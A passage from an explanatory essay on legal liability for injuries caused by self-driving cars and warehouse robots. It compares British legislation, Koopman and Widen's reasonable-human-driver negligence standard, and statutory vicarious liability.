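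Together, the two laws close most of the gap for people injured by self-driving cars on British roads. They don't help anyone injured by a hospital's diagnostic program or by a robot in a private warehouse. The insurer may find it hard to prove which supplier was at fault, but this no longer delays the victim's compensation.

### Holding a computer to a driver's duty of care

Koopman, who testified against Toyota, and the law professor William Widen have proposed a different rule for the United States. A court would ask whether an automated vehicle drove as carefully as a reasonable human driver would. If it didn't, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence, as if the manufacturer had been driving.

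The injured person could then rely on the same kind of evidence as in any other road accident. Herzberg's family, for example, could have argued that a careful driver would have braked for somebody crossing a wide road, without having to explain why the software kept changing its classification of her. In ordinary American product liability cases, claimants often need experts to identify a design defect and suggest a better design, which can cost more than a minor injury claim is worth.

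Koopman and Widen also address cars that ask a person to take back control. Under their proposal, the manufacturer would stay responsible for at least ten seconds after the request, or longer if the situation required it, so it couldn't avoid liability by switching the system off just before a crash.

An automated car might crash far less often than human drivers do and still make mistakes that no person would make. Manufacturers can object that they would have to pay for each of those mistakes, however good their overall record. But a human driver also has to pay for one careless turn after thirty years of safe driving, and a company whose cars crash less often should have fewer claims to pay.

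Koopman and Widen's proposal resembles Burton and colleagues' statutory vicarious liability, since under both, liability depends on whether the machine's conduct would have been negligent in a person. The proposals differ mainly in who pays. Burton and colleagues would make the organisation that uses the machine liable, so that it has no financial reason to prefer a dangerous robot to a careful employee. Koopman and Widen would make the manufacturer liable, which can correct the software in every vehicle. For a warehouse robot, making the operator pay first and letting it recover the money from the manufacturer would preserve both incentives, provided the operator could obtain the evidence for its claim.

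A court could apply the human comparison to the robot by asking what a careful forklift driver would have seen. If the picker's back was visible above the carton, a careful driver would have stopped, and the picker should win. If the carton hid the picker completely, a careful driver might have hit them too, and the picker would have to show instead that the aisle was unsafe or the robot defective. The comparison is less useful for machines that do what no person can, such as forecasting how hydrogen will spread through a ship, because there is no human performance to measure them against.
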